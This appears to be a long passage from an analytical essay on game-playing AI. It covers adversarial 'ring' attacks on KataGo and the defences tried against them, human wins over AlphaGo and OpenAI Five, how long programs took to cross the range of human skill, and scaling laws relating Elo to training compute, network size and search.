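In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues continued this contest and tried two more defences. They first attacked KataGo's network from December 2023, which had trained on rings for a year. One new attacker used another ring and won 65 per cent of its games at 4,096 simulations. A second exploited a different weakness and won 91 per cent at 512 simulations. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not take one back, because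 the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Wu added both attacks to KataGo's training, and by May 2024 their win rates had fallen to 3 per cent and zero. The researchers then trained a third attacker, starting from an older one. It used a larger ring and won 75 per cent at 4,096 simulations.

The second defence alternated between training KataGo and training the attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, before the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. With a modest amount of search, the final network beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, but a ninth attacker still won 59 per cent of its games at 4,096 simulations. Another attacker, from outside the nine rounds, won 81 per cent at 512 simulations but only 4 per cent at 4,096. All the attackers used rings, with differences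 that are subtle to a human. Someone who knew how to stop one version could almost certainly stop the others, but KataGo's network did not generalise in this way.

The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained it by self-play to about the level of a top professional. The transformer had the same weakness. Even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of its games at 512 simulations. The weakness appeared early in training and grew as the program became stronger.

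| Defended program | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 simulations a move | Attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 78% | 467% |

(The last share is so high because the transformer had little training, and because the attacker's total includes the cost of the original attacker it started from.)

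The transformer result makes AlphaZero-style training a more likely cause of the vulnerability than the convolutional design, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did, might also make systems harder to exploit, but the researchers didn't test this in Go.

*Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, points out that the defences did make attacks harder to find. Blocking a known attack also takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the whole weakness. Wu commented on *Beyond the Board* that two of the newer attacks are still ring attacks, which gives this view some support, because one persistent weakness should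 be easier to fix than an endless supply of new ones. But the attack that made KataGo give away stones did not involve rings.

It is unclear how well today's KataGo would do. In May 2024 its developers began releasing larger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not test, and they have since added support for transformers. Neither change is an obvious fix, because the ring weakness persisted after both more training and a new design. Finding weaknesses may also become easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations where a program plays badly without training an attacker.

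### AlphaGo's fourth game and OpenAI Five's public matches

People have also beaten these systems without training a program to attack them. In March 2016, Lee Sedol lost three games in a row to AlphaGo, then won the fourth. Google DeepMind puts the chance of anyone playing his 78th move at 1 in 10,000. According to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, AlphaGo made a fatal mistake on the next move, but its evaluation did not register the problem until move 87 (eTeknix, *Go Grandmaster Applauded After Consolation Win Against Google AI*). The late collapse resembles KataGo's, but Lee had found one strong move in one position rather than a plan he could repeat. He lost the fifth game, which *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) describes as close until the very end.

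OpenAI Five's public matches are closer to the KataGo case, because one team found a strategy that worked repeatedly. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one program, and in April 2019 it invited the public to find out whether the same was true of OpenAI Five. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that the program lost only 42 of more than 7,000 games, ten of them to a single team. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* adds that this team won ten games in a row by split-pushing, which means attacking buildings in several places at once instead of fighting as a group. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so the program's overall win rate of 99.4 per cent was a very poor guide to its chances against this team.

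After the professional team OG lost 2–0 to OpenAI Five, its player N0tail said in an interview quoted by Irpan (2019) that OG would win at least one game out of five, and would win more often over ten. OG never got to play a longer series to test this.

### Are the margins real?

The programs' margins over humans may partly depend on which opponents they played. The professionals who lost to AlphaGo had not spent months studying a copy of it for weaknesses. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, which corresponds to a human lead of about 460 Elo points.

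One argument for taking the margins at face value is that these weaknesses hardly matter in ordinary play. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts practised with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before they did. Their attacker needed about a million training games to find it. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's defended networks from December 2023 and May 2024 are still stronger than the best humans in normal games, even with only 64 simulations a move.

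Even in normal games, the lead over humans may be smaller than the ratings suggest. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, for years the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap against KataGo and won two of three games, apparently without using a ring attack. Three games is a small sample, but the result suggests a lead of about two stones over the best human, rather than three or four.

The margins therefore seem real against opponents who play normally, and the weaknesses do not show that an ordinary professional could beat KataGo in an even game. The weaknesses are rare and hard to find, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the opponent chooses half the moves and can steer towards positions that would otherwise almost never occur. Once someone has found a weakness, others can also use it without repeating the search. Pelrine learned the plan from game records, and other players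 have since used it against several leading programs. If "superhuman" means better than any human who has had time to study the program, the KataGo of 2022 was not superhuman, despite its rating.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and some systems for other games, such as Pluribus, aim more directly at being hard to exploit. The Stratego program Ataraxos won its series against a top player who was free to adapt to it. A long series like this is better evidence of worst-case strength than a rating, but a person looking for weaknesses over a few dozen games is a much milder test than a program that trains on a million games.

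## How long it takes to pass through the range of human skill

After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any human chess player. Programmers had needed about half a century to bring chess programs from beginner level to the level of the best human. Both figures are times taken to pass through the range of human skill, but the four hours were a single training run, while the half century spans the history of a field.

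### Within a single training run

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random play. The short run lasted about three days. The long run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes the program's play at several points.

| Training time | Run | What the program could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | Moves at random |
| 3 hours | Short | Grabs stones greedily, like a human beginner |
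| 19 hours | Short | Shows the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive |
| Under 24 hours | Short | Beats a network of the same design trained on human games |
| 36 hours | Short | Passes AlphaGo Lee |
| 72 hours | Short | Beats AlphaGo Lee 100–0; the run ends |
| About 21 days | Long | Passes AlphaGo Master |
| 40 days | Long | The run ends; the program then beats Master 89–11 |

The date for passing Master comes from a rating chart that Silver and Hassabis published. The program was improving slowly by then, so the date is approximate.

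AlphaGo Lee's rating was close to that of Ke Jie, the best human player, so 36 hours is also a fair estimate of when AlphaGo Zero passed the best human. If its play at three hours marks the bottom of the human range, the program crossed the whole range in about 33 hours. The three-hour estimate is less certain, because DeepMind's researchers were describing the style of a sample game and did not test the program against beginners.

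AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from people. Ladders, long capturing sequences that can run across the board, are among the first things a human player learns, but the program learned them only much later in training. Its rating at a given hour therefore measures how often it would win, but not which parts of human knowledge it had acquired.

Silver and colleagues first gave AlphaZero's training times in a December 2017 preprint. In the final paper, published in *Science* a year later, the times for chess and shogi had hardly changed, but the time for Go had nearly quadrupled.

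| Game | Program to pass | Preprint | Published paper | Length of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours, 300,000 steps | 4 hours, 300,000 steps | 9 hours in both |
| Shogi | Elmo | Under 2 hours, 110,000 steps | 2 hours, 110,000 steps | 12 hours in both |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours, 165,000 steps | 30 hours, 74,000 steps | 34 hours, then 13 days |

A step is one adjustment of the network, using 4,096 positions. In the published Go run, AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee in fewer than half as many steps as in the preprint, but each step took about nine times as long. The published runs used 16 chips to train the network, compared with 64 in the preprint. The number of chips can't be the whole explanation, because the chess and shogi runs took no longer than before. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, write only that the paper "confirms and updates"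 the preliminary results. The published 30 hours is the better figure, but the change shows how much the time needed to pass through the human range can depend on the training set-up, even when the game and the basic method stay the same.

The programs in the table are also imperfect stand-ins for the best human. Stockfish was much stronger than any person, so AlphaZero must have passed the best human chess player before it passed Stockfish at four hours.

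DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate these games, but a run on a small machine can also pass through the range of human skill within days. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a chess program from random play for 2.5 days on eight consumer graphics cards. With 100,000 simulations a move, which Braun estimates at under five seconds of thinking, the program reached 3,251 Elo. This rating comes from games against Stockfish 13 with a limited search, so it is not directly comparable with human ratings, but it is about 370 points above the human record, which leaves some room for error. Without any search, the same network reached only 1,658 Elo.

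### Over the history of a field

The research group AI Impacts has estimated when programs for several games first played at a beginner's level and when they first matched the best human players.

| Game | Beginner level | Top of the range | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| English draughts (checkers) | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
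| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional level only) | About 20 |

The starting point in chess is the Bernstein program of 1957. Its rating of about 800 comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source. For the endpoint, AI Impacts chose the year in which the program Rybka reached 2,902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, which is higher than any human rating before or since. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match does not prove a higher rating. Ending with Deep Blue would shorten the crossing to 40 years. Another unsourced chart shows a program rated above 1,000 in about 1950, and starting there would lengthen the crossing to 56 years. The exact length is uncertain, but every reasonable choice of start and end gives several decades.

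*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that Go programs took between 30 and 49 years to pass through the range of human skill. Early programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings, which is why the estimate relies on informed guesses from a Go wiki and from David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program. These guesses suggest that programs were already better than beginners by 1987. The upper limit of 49 years counts from the first Go program, in 1968.

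Grace bases the endpoint on AlphaGo's May 2017 match against Ke Jie and AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over the version of AlphaGo that played in that match. Grace argues that if that version could have beaten Ke Jie in more than 11 per cent of games, AlphaGo Zero would have beaten him more than half the time. Results between programs do not always carry over to games against humans, but using the Lee Sedol match as the endpoint instead would change the total by only a year.

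The evidence for draughts is weaker. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) measures from Samuel's television demonstration of his program in February 1956 to a 1994 match in which Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer. Part of the evidence for the skill of Samuel's program is a story that showing it to IBM's shareholders raised the share price by 15 points. A more useful account, quoted in a note, comes from Jonathan Schaeffer, who says the program could easily beat novices. The six draws in 1994 show that Chinook was about as good as Tinsley, but not that it was better.

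The StarCraft estimate is the weakest of the four. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates beginner level to the game's release in 1998, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The endpoint is AlphaStar's win over Grzegorz Komincz, who had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit. But AlphaStar played StarCraft II, while the 1998 starting point is for the original game. Neither this version of AlphaStar nor the 2019 Grandmaster version had been shown to reach the top of the human range.

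It is generally harder to date when a program reaches the bottom of the human range than when it reaches the top. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes trying to measure crossing times for several tasks and then switching to a different question, partly because some programs are tested only against experts.

### Why a run is so much shorter

In Go, 30 years is about 7,000 times as long as 36 hours. In chess, 49 years is about 100,000 times as long as four hours.

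Some of this difference comes from running many machines at once. AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each move in training. At roughly 200 moves a game, the 4.9 million games of its short run would have taken about 12 years if played one after another. AlphaZero's 30 hours on 5,000 chips equal 17 years on one chip. Better methods can also reduce the machine-years needed. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained KataGo for 19 days on about 27 graphics processors, or 1.4 processor-years. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, which had used about 74 processor-years.

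The rest of the difference comes from earlier research. Before 2017, researchers had already used self-play to train two Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, but both reached only a weak amateur level. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) traces parts of AlphaGo's method to work from the 1990s, including self-play training and using a neural network to narrow down candidate moves. AlphaGo's tree search came from Go research in 2006, and its network design came from image recognition. The earlier systems all ran at a far smaller scale than AlphaGo.

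DeepMind's researchers measured the effect of network design by training several networks on the same set of games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with the newer one added more than 600 Elo points, and merging its two networks into one added roughly another 600. AlphaGo Zero had both advantages from the start of training, but the 36 hours do not include the time people spent inventing and testing them.

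Crossing times within a run also leave out earlier runs, so they are closer to the time needed to repeat a success than to the time needed to first achieve it. DeepMind used a network from a preliminary run to tune the search settings for AlphaGo Zero's short run, then tuned them again for the long one. Braun's 2.5 days cover only the last of five training campaigns. Braun also had to correct several mistakes, including a rule for choosing new networks that once replaced the current player with one about 270 Elo points weaker.

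### Counting games instead of hours

The programs seem to learn faster when training is measured in hours rather than games, because they play so many games per hour. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) estimates that Lee Sedol had played around 50,000 games in his life. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its short run, 98 times as many, and 29 million in its long run, 580 times as many. The paper does not explain its estimate for Lee, who would have had to play about five games a day for 27 years to reach it. The estimate is probably too high, and a lower one would make the gap wider.

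AlphaGo Zero reached Lee's level partway through those games. If it played at a steady rate, it passed AlphaGo Lee after about 2.5 million of them, roughly 50 times Lee's lifetime total. The gap was much larger at the start. After three hours AlphaGo Zero had played about 200,000 games and still resembled a beginner, whereas a person can learn enough from a few games to beat someone who has only just learned the rules. By this rough count, it needed tens of thousands of times as many games as a person to get through the beginner stage.

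One reason is that people do not start from nothing. Lake and colleagues point out that a new player already understands what a game is, what an opponent wants and how objects fit together in space, and can learn from explanations and from watching others. Lee had also learned from other people's games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes human Go knowledge as the product of "millions of games played over thousands of years", and AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games is not many by that standard. This is arguably the fairer comparison, since AlphaGo Zero had to discover everything that Lee's teachers could pass on to him. But the human total is very rough. Counting casual games would make it much higher, although most of them left no record for others to study.

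People also learn more from the games they play. Lake and colleagues note that a good Go player can adapt to a larger board, a differently shaped one or a changed rule, while AlphaGo would have had to be reprogrammed and retrained. KataGo partly overcomes this limitation, since one network learned several board sizes and sets of rules in 4.2 million games. But it trained on those variations, so this does not show that it could adapt to a new one as a person would.

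Self-play systems have come to need fewer games. According to Lake and colleagues, the AlphaGo that faced Lee had learned from 160,000 human games and at least 100 million of its own. AlphaGo Zero surpassed it with about a fortieth as many self-play games, though it ran 1,600 simulations for every move. Even so, it passed through the human range quickly mainly because it could play millions of games in a short time, not because it learned much from each one.

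### Which crossing time is better for warning

Someone who wants to predict when a program will pass the best humans might use the field's history, because outsiders can follow it and it includes the research that a single training run leaves out. Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006. At that rate, an observer who saw a program reach 2,500 would have had about nine years before programs reached today's human record.

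Progress that is slow on average can still be fast at the end. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, points out that Go programs took twenty years to go from losing to children, even with a large head start, to beating Lee Sedol, but only about six months of that came after their first win over a professional. Most Go researchers outside DeepMind had not expected a champion-level program soon, and according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* they had good reasons.

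Something similar happened in StarCraft. A researcher who wrote about the game for Game Developer had expected that improving on existing methods and reaching professional level would take several years, and admitted to being wrong after AlphaStar's wins. AlphaStar beat Komincz about two years after DeepMind and the game's publisher announced their project in November 2016, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. AI has also crossed the whole range of human skill quickly in some areas. In image recognition, it took three years to go from an untrained person's accuracy to a trained person's, after more than 14 years below both, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

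The argument for using the length of a run is that it is the only delay left once a working method and enough hardware exist. It matters most to the developers, who can watch the program improve. AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly, and DeepMind's system tested a new version roughly every six minutes, so its researchers could have predicted the crossing, but only hours or perhaps a day ahead. The length of a run also indicates how soon other groups can follow once one has succeeded. It doesn't indicate when the first success will come, because a run with an inadequate method may never cross the range, as NeuroGo and RLGO showed.

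A field's history is the better guide for an outsider, but only if they look at the stretch just below the threshold rather than the average over the whole range. Nine years passed between Deep Blue's win over Kasparov and Rybka's record rating. In Go, observers had only the five months between AlphaGo's wins over Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to notice that the existing forecasts were wrong. Outsiders get the least warning when one well-equipped group makes most of the progress between publications, because the public record then stops when it would be most useful.

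## How strength grows with compute, network size and self-play data

AlphaGo Zero's rating rose steeply on the first day of training but only slowly by the end of its 40-day run. Researchers have since trained hundreds of small self-play programs on simpler games to find the rule behind such curves. In several of these games, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about the same number of Elo points until the program comes close to perfect play. This gain varies widely between games, and in two games larger networks eventually played worse.

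### Hex on seven board sizes

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose it because the rules are simple and the game works on a board of any size. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Saving each model at intervals during training produced 2,800 players, and those for the same board size played each other in matches of 1,024 games. The best also played MoHex, which plays perfectly and is assigned a rating of zero.

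Each model's rating followed an S-shaped curve. It stayed near random play at first, then rose steadily, then levelled off. For every board size, Jones took the highest rating that any model had reached with a given amount of compute. This "compute frontier" is flat at the bottom, where no model has yet learned anything, and flat at the top, where the best models play perfectly. In between it is close to a straight line if compute is on a logarithmic scale:

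Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × b − 4,400

Here C is the training compute in FLOP and b is the width of the board. Jones rounds the first coefficient to 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. The second means that adding one row and one column lowers the rating by 430 Elo, and offsetting that takes about seven times as much compute (10^(430/510)). Perfect play on a 9×9 board therefore needs roughly 118,000 times as much compute as on a 3×3 board (7⁶), although training to that level still took under three hours on one consumer graphics card.

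Jones also writes that with each step in board size, the compute needed to rise above random play grows fourfold and the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 Elo. These two figures are hard to reconcile with the others. If strength rises by 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, and the compute needed for perfect play grows sevenfold per step, then fourfold growth in the compute needed to beat random play would widen the gap by only about 120 Elo. The fitted coefficients give 270 Elo. They agree with the slope and the sevenfold growth, so those two results are safer to rely on.

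A curve fitted only to small boards also predicted the frontier on larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as Jones added more board sizes to the fit.

Jones found no sudden jumps in rating as compute or board size increased. A jump might have meant that a network had found a key insight, and Jones had not known beforehand whether any would appear. Jones cautions that their absence could be a result of Hex's simple rules. A smooth rating also does not rule out sudden gains in particular skills. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training, yet its rating rose smoothly, presumably because a rating reflects many skills that a program learns at different times.

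The study included no human players. It measures how fast strength grows with compute, but not where on the curve the human range lies.

### Why double the compute might win two games in three

Jones noticed that a program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two games in three, and compared this to a toy model. Suppose each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times in three.

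If two players draw n and m numbers from the same distribution and the highest number wins, the first player wins with probability n/(n + m), or 1/(1 + m/n). This is the Elo formula for a lead of 400 × log₁₀(n/m), so ten times as many draws are worth exactly 400 Elo, whatever the distribution. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) proves this for any system that makes independent attempts at a task and keeps the best one. The paper uses a line of 400 Elo per tenfold increase in compute as a yardstick, because a system with a steeper slope gains more from extra compute than it would from starting afresh. Several of the coding agents tested began above the line and fell below it as they used more compute.

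Jones suggests that Hex might work like the toy model, with each program holding a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute and the better strategy winning. Jones also calls the match between the model and the Hex results serendipity, which is fair because the match is only approximate. At 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, doubling the compute adds 150 points and should win 70 per cent of games, compared with 67 per cent under the toy model. The difference grows with the gap in compute. Against an opponent with 100 times as much, the weaker side would win about one game in 100 under the toy model and one in 317 at the Hex slope.

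### Connect Four, Pentago and the best network size

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, looked for the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players try to line up five pieces and must rotate one quarter of the board after each placement. A player can have up to 288 moves to choose from, compared with seven in Connect Four. Neumann and Gros varied network width from 4 to 256 neurons and repeated each training run six times, because runs with identical settings can turn out differently.

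They report playing strength, γ, instead of Elo. A player with strength γ₁ has an expected score of γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂) against a player with strength γ₂, and the Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀(γ). If Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, strength follows a power law, γ ∝ C^α, where α is the Elo gained per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400.

| What grows tenfold | Exponent in Connect Four | Exponent in Pentago | Elo gained |
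|---|---|---|---|
| Network parameters, with ample training | 0.88 | 0.87 | About 350 |
| Training compute, with the best network size | 0.55 | 0.55 | About 220 |

In Connect Four, the trend for network size held until the programs were within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver. The compute exponent is 0.55, much lower than the figure of about 1.3 that Neumann and Gros give for Hex. At 0.55, a program with twice its opponent's compute wins 59 per cent of games, which is less than in the toy model. Neumann and Gros do not know why the exponents differ. The games may scale differently, or the difference may come from the networks, since Jones made networks both deeper and wider while Neumann and Gros only made them wider.

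The exponents for Connect Four and Pentago are nearly identical, and Neumann and Gros suggest that whole classes of games might share the same exponents. Two games are little evidence for this, and Hex, where players also place pieces on an empty board, does not fit the pattern.

The two power laws together determine how large a network to train. Strength grows as N^0.88 with the number of parameters N, and as C^0.55 with compute C when the network is the best size. Both must hold at once, so the best N grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. With ten times the compute, the best network is roughly four times as large, which leaves a factor of about 2.4 for more self-play.

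Training a small network until it levels off wastes compute, because the networks on the frontier were still improving when larger ones overtook them. If the law for Connect Four and Pentago also held for Go, chess and shogi, DeepMind could have reached higher ratings with the same training compute by using networks up to 100 times larger. Neumann and Gros think the long, nearly flat ends of DeepMind's training curves may be a sign of this. The factor of 100 is very uncertain, because their own networks had a simpler design and played much smaller games.

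A smaller network evaluates each position faster, so it can search more within a time limit. Neumann and Gros tested this by giving fully trained Connect Four programs the same amount of compute for each move. Larger networks were still stronger, but only up to a certain size. That size increased with the compute available per move.

Larger networks also learned more from the same number of self-play positions. This matters little for AlphaZero, which can always play more games, but it would matter in robotics, where a robot must physically move to produce each example.

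*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) applies the same kind of curve to single-player tasks. Average scores may not change smoothly with compute, so the paper converts performance into Elo by simulating two-player games between trained agents. It then fits a straight line between Elo and the logarithm of compute. The paper uses this form because Elo is already a logarithmic scale, so the fit is weaker evidence for the rule than the board-game studies are.

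### Common positions and the order of learning

One possible cause of these power laws is that some positions occur far more often than others. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) ranked the positions in their programs' training games from most to least common and found that the frequency of the nth position was roughly proportional to 1/n^α, with α between 0.8 and 1. This pattern is known as Zipf's law, and word frequencies in a text follow it too.

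In games, the frequency of a position is roughly one divided by its rank by frequency, because of the way moves branch. Suppose every position has b possible moves, both sides move at random, and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position. After d moves there are b^d positions, each with a frequency of 1/b^d and a rank of around b^d. Real rules and skilled play smooth out the steps in frequency between one move and the next but leave the overall pattern in place. Openings in human games of chess and Go have a similar distribution, but human taste is probably not the cause, since programs that never saw a human game produce it too.

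In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory of language models that links Zipf's law to scaling. It assumes that a model learns many separate skills, starting with those needed most often, and that each skill takes up a fixed amount of network capacity. A network twice as large learns twice as many skills, but the additional ones are needed less often and so reduce the total error less. If the skills' frequencies follow Zipf's law, the remaining error falls as a power of network size.

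The board-game programs partly fit this theory. They predicted the result most accurately in the most common positions, even though these are the hardest to analyse. These positions come early in the game, when the most possibilities remain, and a conventional search program needed far longer to solve them than the rare ones. Neumann and Gros also changed how randomly the finished Connect Four programs chose among good moves. The distribution of positions and the scaling exponent changed together, even within a range where the quality of the moves hardly changed. This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation between games would be.

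But the theory does not explain the size of the exponents. Its formula requires frequencies to fall faster than 1/n, and in the training games they fell at about that rate or more slowly. Error also rose gradually with rank, whereas the theory predicts a sharp step between learned and unlearned skills. Board positions are probably not separate skills, since what a network learns from one position helps with others. Nobody has a formula that converts errors in these forecasts into Elo.

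### Larger networks that play worse

In two exceptions, checkers and Oware (a traditional African game of capturing seeds), strength grew with network size up to a point and then fell, which researchers call inverse scaling. The programs had not reached perfect play, since other Oware programs that Neumann and Gros trained with different settings reached higher ratings.

They first point out that players in these games remove pieces until one side has none left, so games that began very differently often finish in the same few positions. As a result, near-empty boards are among the most common positions in the training data. In Connect Four and Pentago, where players only add pieces, almost all late positions are rare.

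The largest Oware networks predicted results better than smaller ones in late positions and worse in early ones. The late-position gain doesn't make up for the early-position loss, because tree search can work out a nearly finished game with little help from the network but depends on the network's predictions in the opening. The largest network's error on early positions fell at first and rose again towards the end of training, so it had learned those positions and then partly forgotten them. Neumann and Gros suspect that the training targets are responsible, because the correct prediction for a nearly finished game stays the same throughout training, while the correct prediction for an opening changes as the program gets better at playing the rest of the game.

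This account is plausible but incomplete. Leaving all late positions out of the training data did not solve the problem in Oware, and the pattern is harder to see in checkers. If the account is right, chess and Go should be less affected, since Go games usually end with a full board and checkmate often comes with many pieces left. All the networks in the study were small and had a simple design. Still, the results show that a straight-line trend fitted to small networks can reverse without warning, and whether it does may depend on the rules of the game.

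### Search at test time

A developer can also make a finished program stronger without any further training, by giving its search more test-time compute.

Jones trained 9×9 Hex models with searches of 64 positions, then tested them with searches of 1 to 512. A model with ten times the training compute could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search. For example, if one model needs to search 225 positions per move, a model with ten times its training compute needs about 15, and one with 100 times needs just one. Since ten times the training compute adds 500 Elo, fifteen times the search must add about the same, or roughly 425 Elo per tenfold increase in search.

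Jones had expected test-time compute to be a poor substitute for training, because a search uses so little compute next to a training run. Jones's explanation is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions that might arise. Which is the better use of compute depends on how many moves the program will play, because extra search has to be repeated at every move and extra training is done only once.

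In Go, AlphaGo Zero's network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and searching for five seconds per move raised that to 5,185. At its training speed of 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, five seconds allows about 20,000 simulations, so the gain averages roughly 500 Elo per tenfold increase in search.

An average hides how quickly the gains shrink. Braun measured one chess network at several levels of search:

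| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Some of the decline may come from running simulations in parallel. To save time, the program ran 4 and then 16 at once at the two highest levels, so each started without the results of the others. But search could not make up for a weak network. Braun trained a version with about a thirteenth of the parameters, and with 100,000 simulations it reached 2,873, no better than the full network with 1,000.

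How a program uses computation in its search can matter more than how much it uses. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a system for competitive Pokémon, where a search has to consider both players' choices and chance at every turn. Giving the search more computation soon stopped helping. Most of the extra computation went into considering more options at each turn, but the network's evaluations were too coarse to make those options useful. The system did better when its developers used the computation to look further ahead and calculate each turn more precisely, which took four to six times as long.

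### Chess from beginner to human record

These slopes give an estimate of how much compute it takes to pass through the human range. In chess, that range runs from the Bernstein program's 800 to the human record of 2,882, a span of 2,082 points. At 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, a self-play program would need about 14,600 times (10^(2,082/500)) as much compute to reach the record as to reach 800.

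This uses a slope from Hex, and the result depends heavily on which slope is used. The last column of the table gives the further increase needed to lead the record by 700 points, about the lead of today's best engines.

| Elo per tenfold compute | Source of the slope | Compute factor from 800 to 2,882 | Further factor for a 700-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Hex | 14,600 | 25 |
| 400 | Toy model | 160,000 | 56 |
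| 220 | Connect Four and Pentago | 2.9 billion | 1,500 |

With any of these slopes, a run on a fixed set of machines gains rating more slowly as the hours pass. Suppose a run follows the Hex slope and passes the human record after 100 hours. It would have reached 1,882 after one hour and 2,382 after ten, and gained only 150 points in the last 50 hours before the record. Another 100 hours would put it 150 points above the record. A 700-point lead would take 2,500 hours in total, so 96 per cent of the training would come after it passed the record.

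A wide margin is therefore mostly a result of continuing to spend after the threshold. A developer who stops as soon as the program beats the champion will have a small margin, even if the program went from beginner to champion very quickly. (The example fails near the bottom of the range. It implies that the program reached 800 after 25 seconds, but real runs spend some time close to random play before the straight line begins.)

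Large gains also require more than training the same network for longer. The slope of 500 describes the best results from networks of many sizes, but each individual network levels off. Braun's chess program reached a plateau of about 2,400 when it searched only 64 positions a move, and Braun expects longer training to add only tens of points. A larger network that started from the same play only matched it. Braun suggests trying much larger networks, deeper searches in self-play and more fresh games, all of which require more compute.

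By the same arithmetic, if one developer's compute grows tenfold a year and another's only doubles, the gap between their programs widens by about 350 Elo a year at the Hex slope. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the slower developer eventually catches up on any measure with an upper limit. Perfect play puts a limit on Elo, so the gap in chess would have to close at some point, and it may already be closing if engines are as close to perfect play as Regan's estimate implies.

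### The slope in Go from AlphaGo Zero's two runs

AlphaGo Zero's three-day and 40-day runs allow a rough check in Go, a game that people play seriously. The 40-day run ended with a rating of 5,185. The three-day run's final rating is less certain, because *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* plots it on a chart but does not state it in the text. The usual figure of about 4,300 comes from Pascutto (2017), *Zero performance*, a post to a mailing list for Go programmers that points to a table on Reddit. If that figure is right, the 40-day run finished about 885 points higher than the three-day run.

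The slope depends on how one counts the compute:

| Measure of compute | Short run | Long run | Ratio | Elo per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of training | 3 | 40 | 13.3 | 790 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million | 5.9 | 1,150 |
| Games × network depth | 4.9 million × 20 | 29 million × 40 | 11.8 | 825 |

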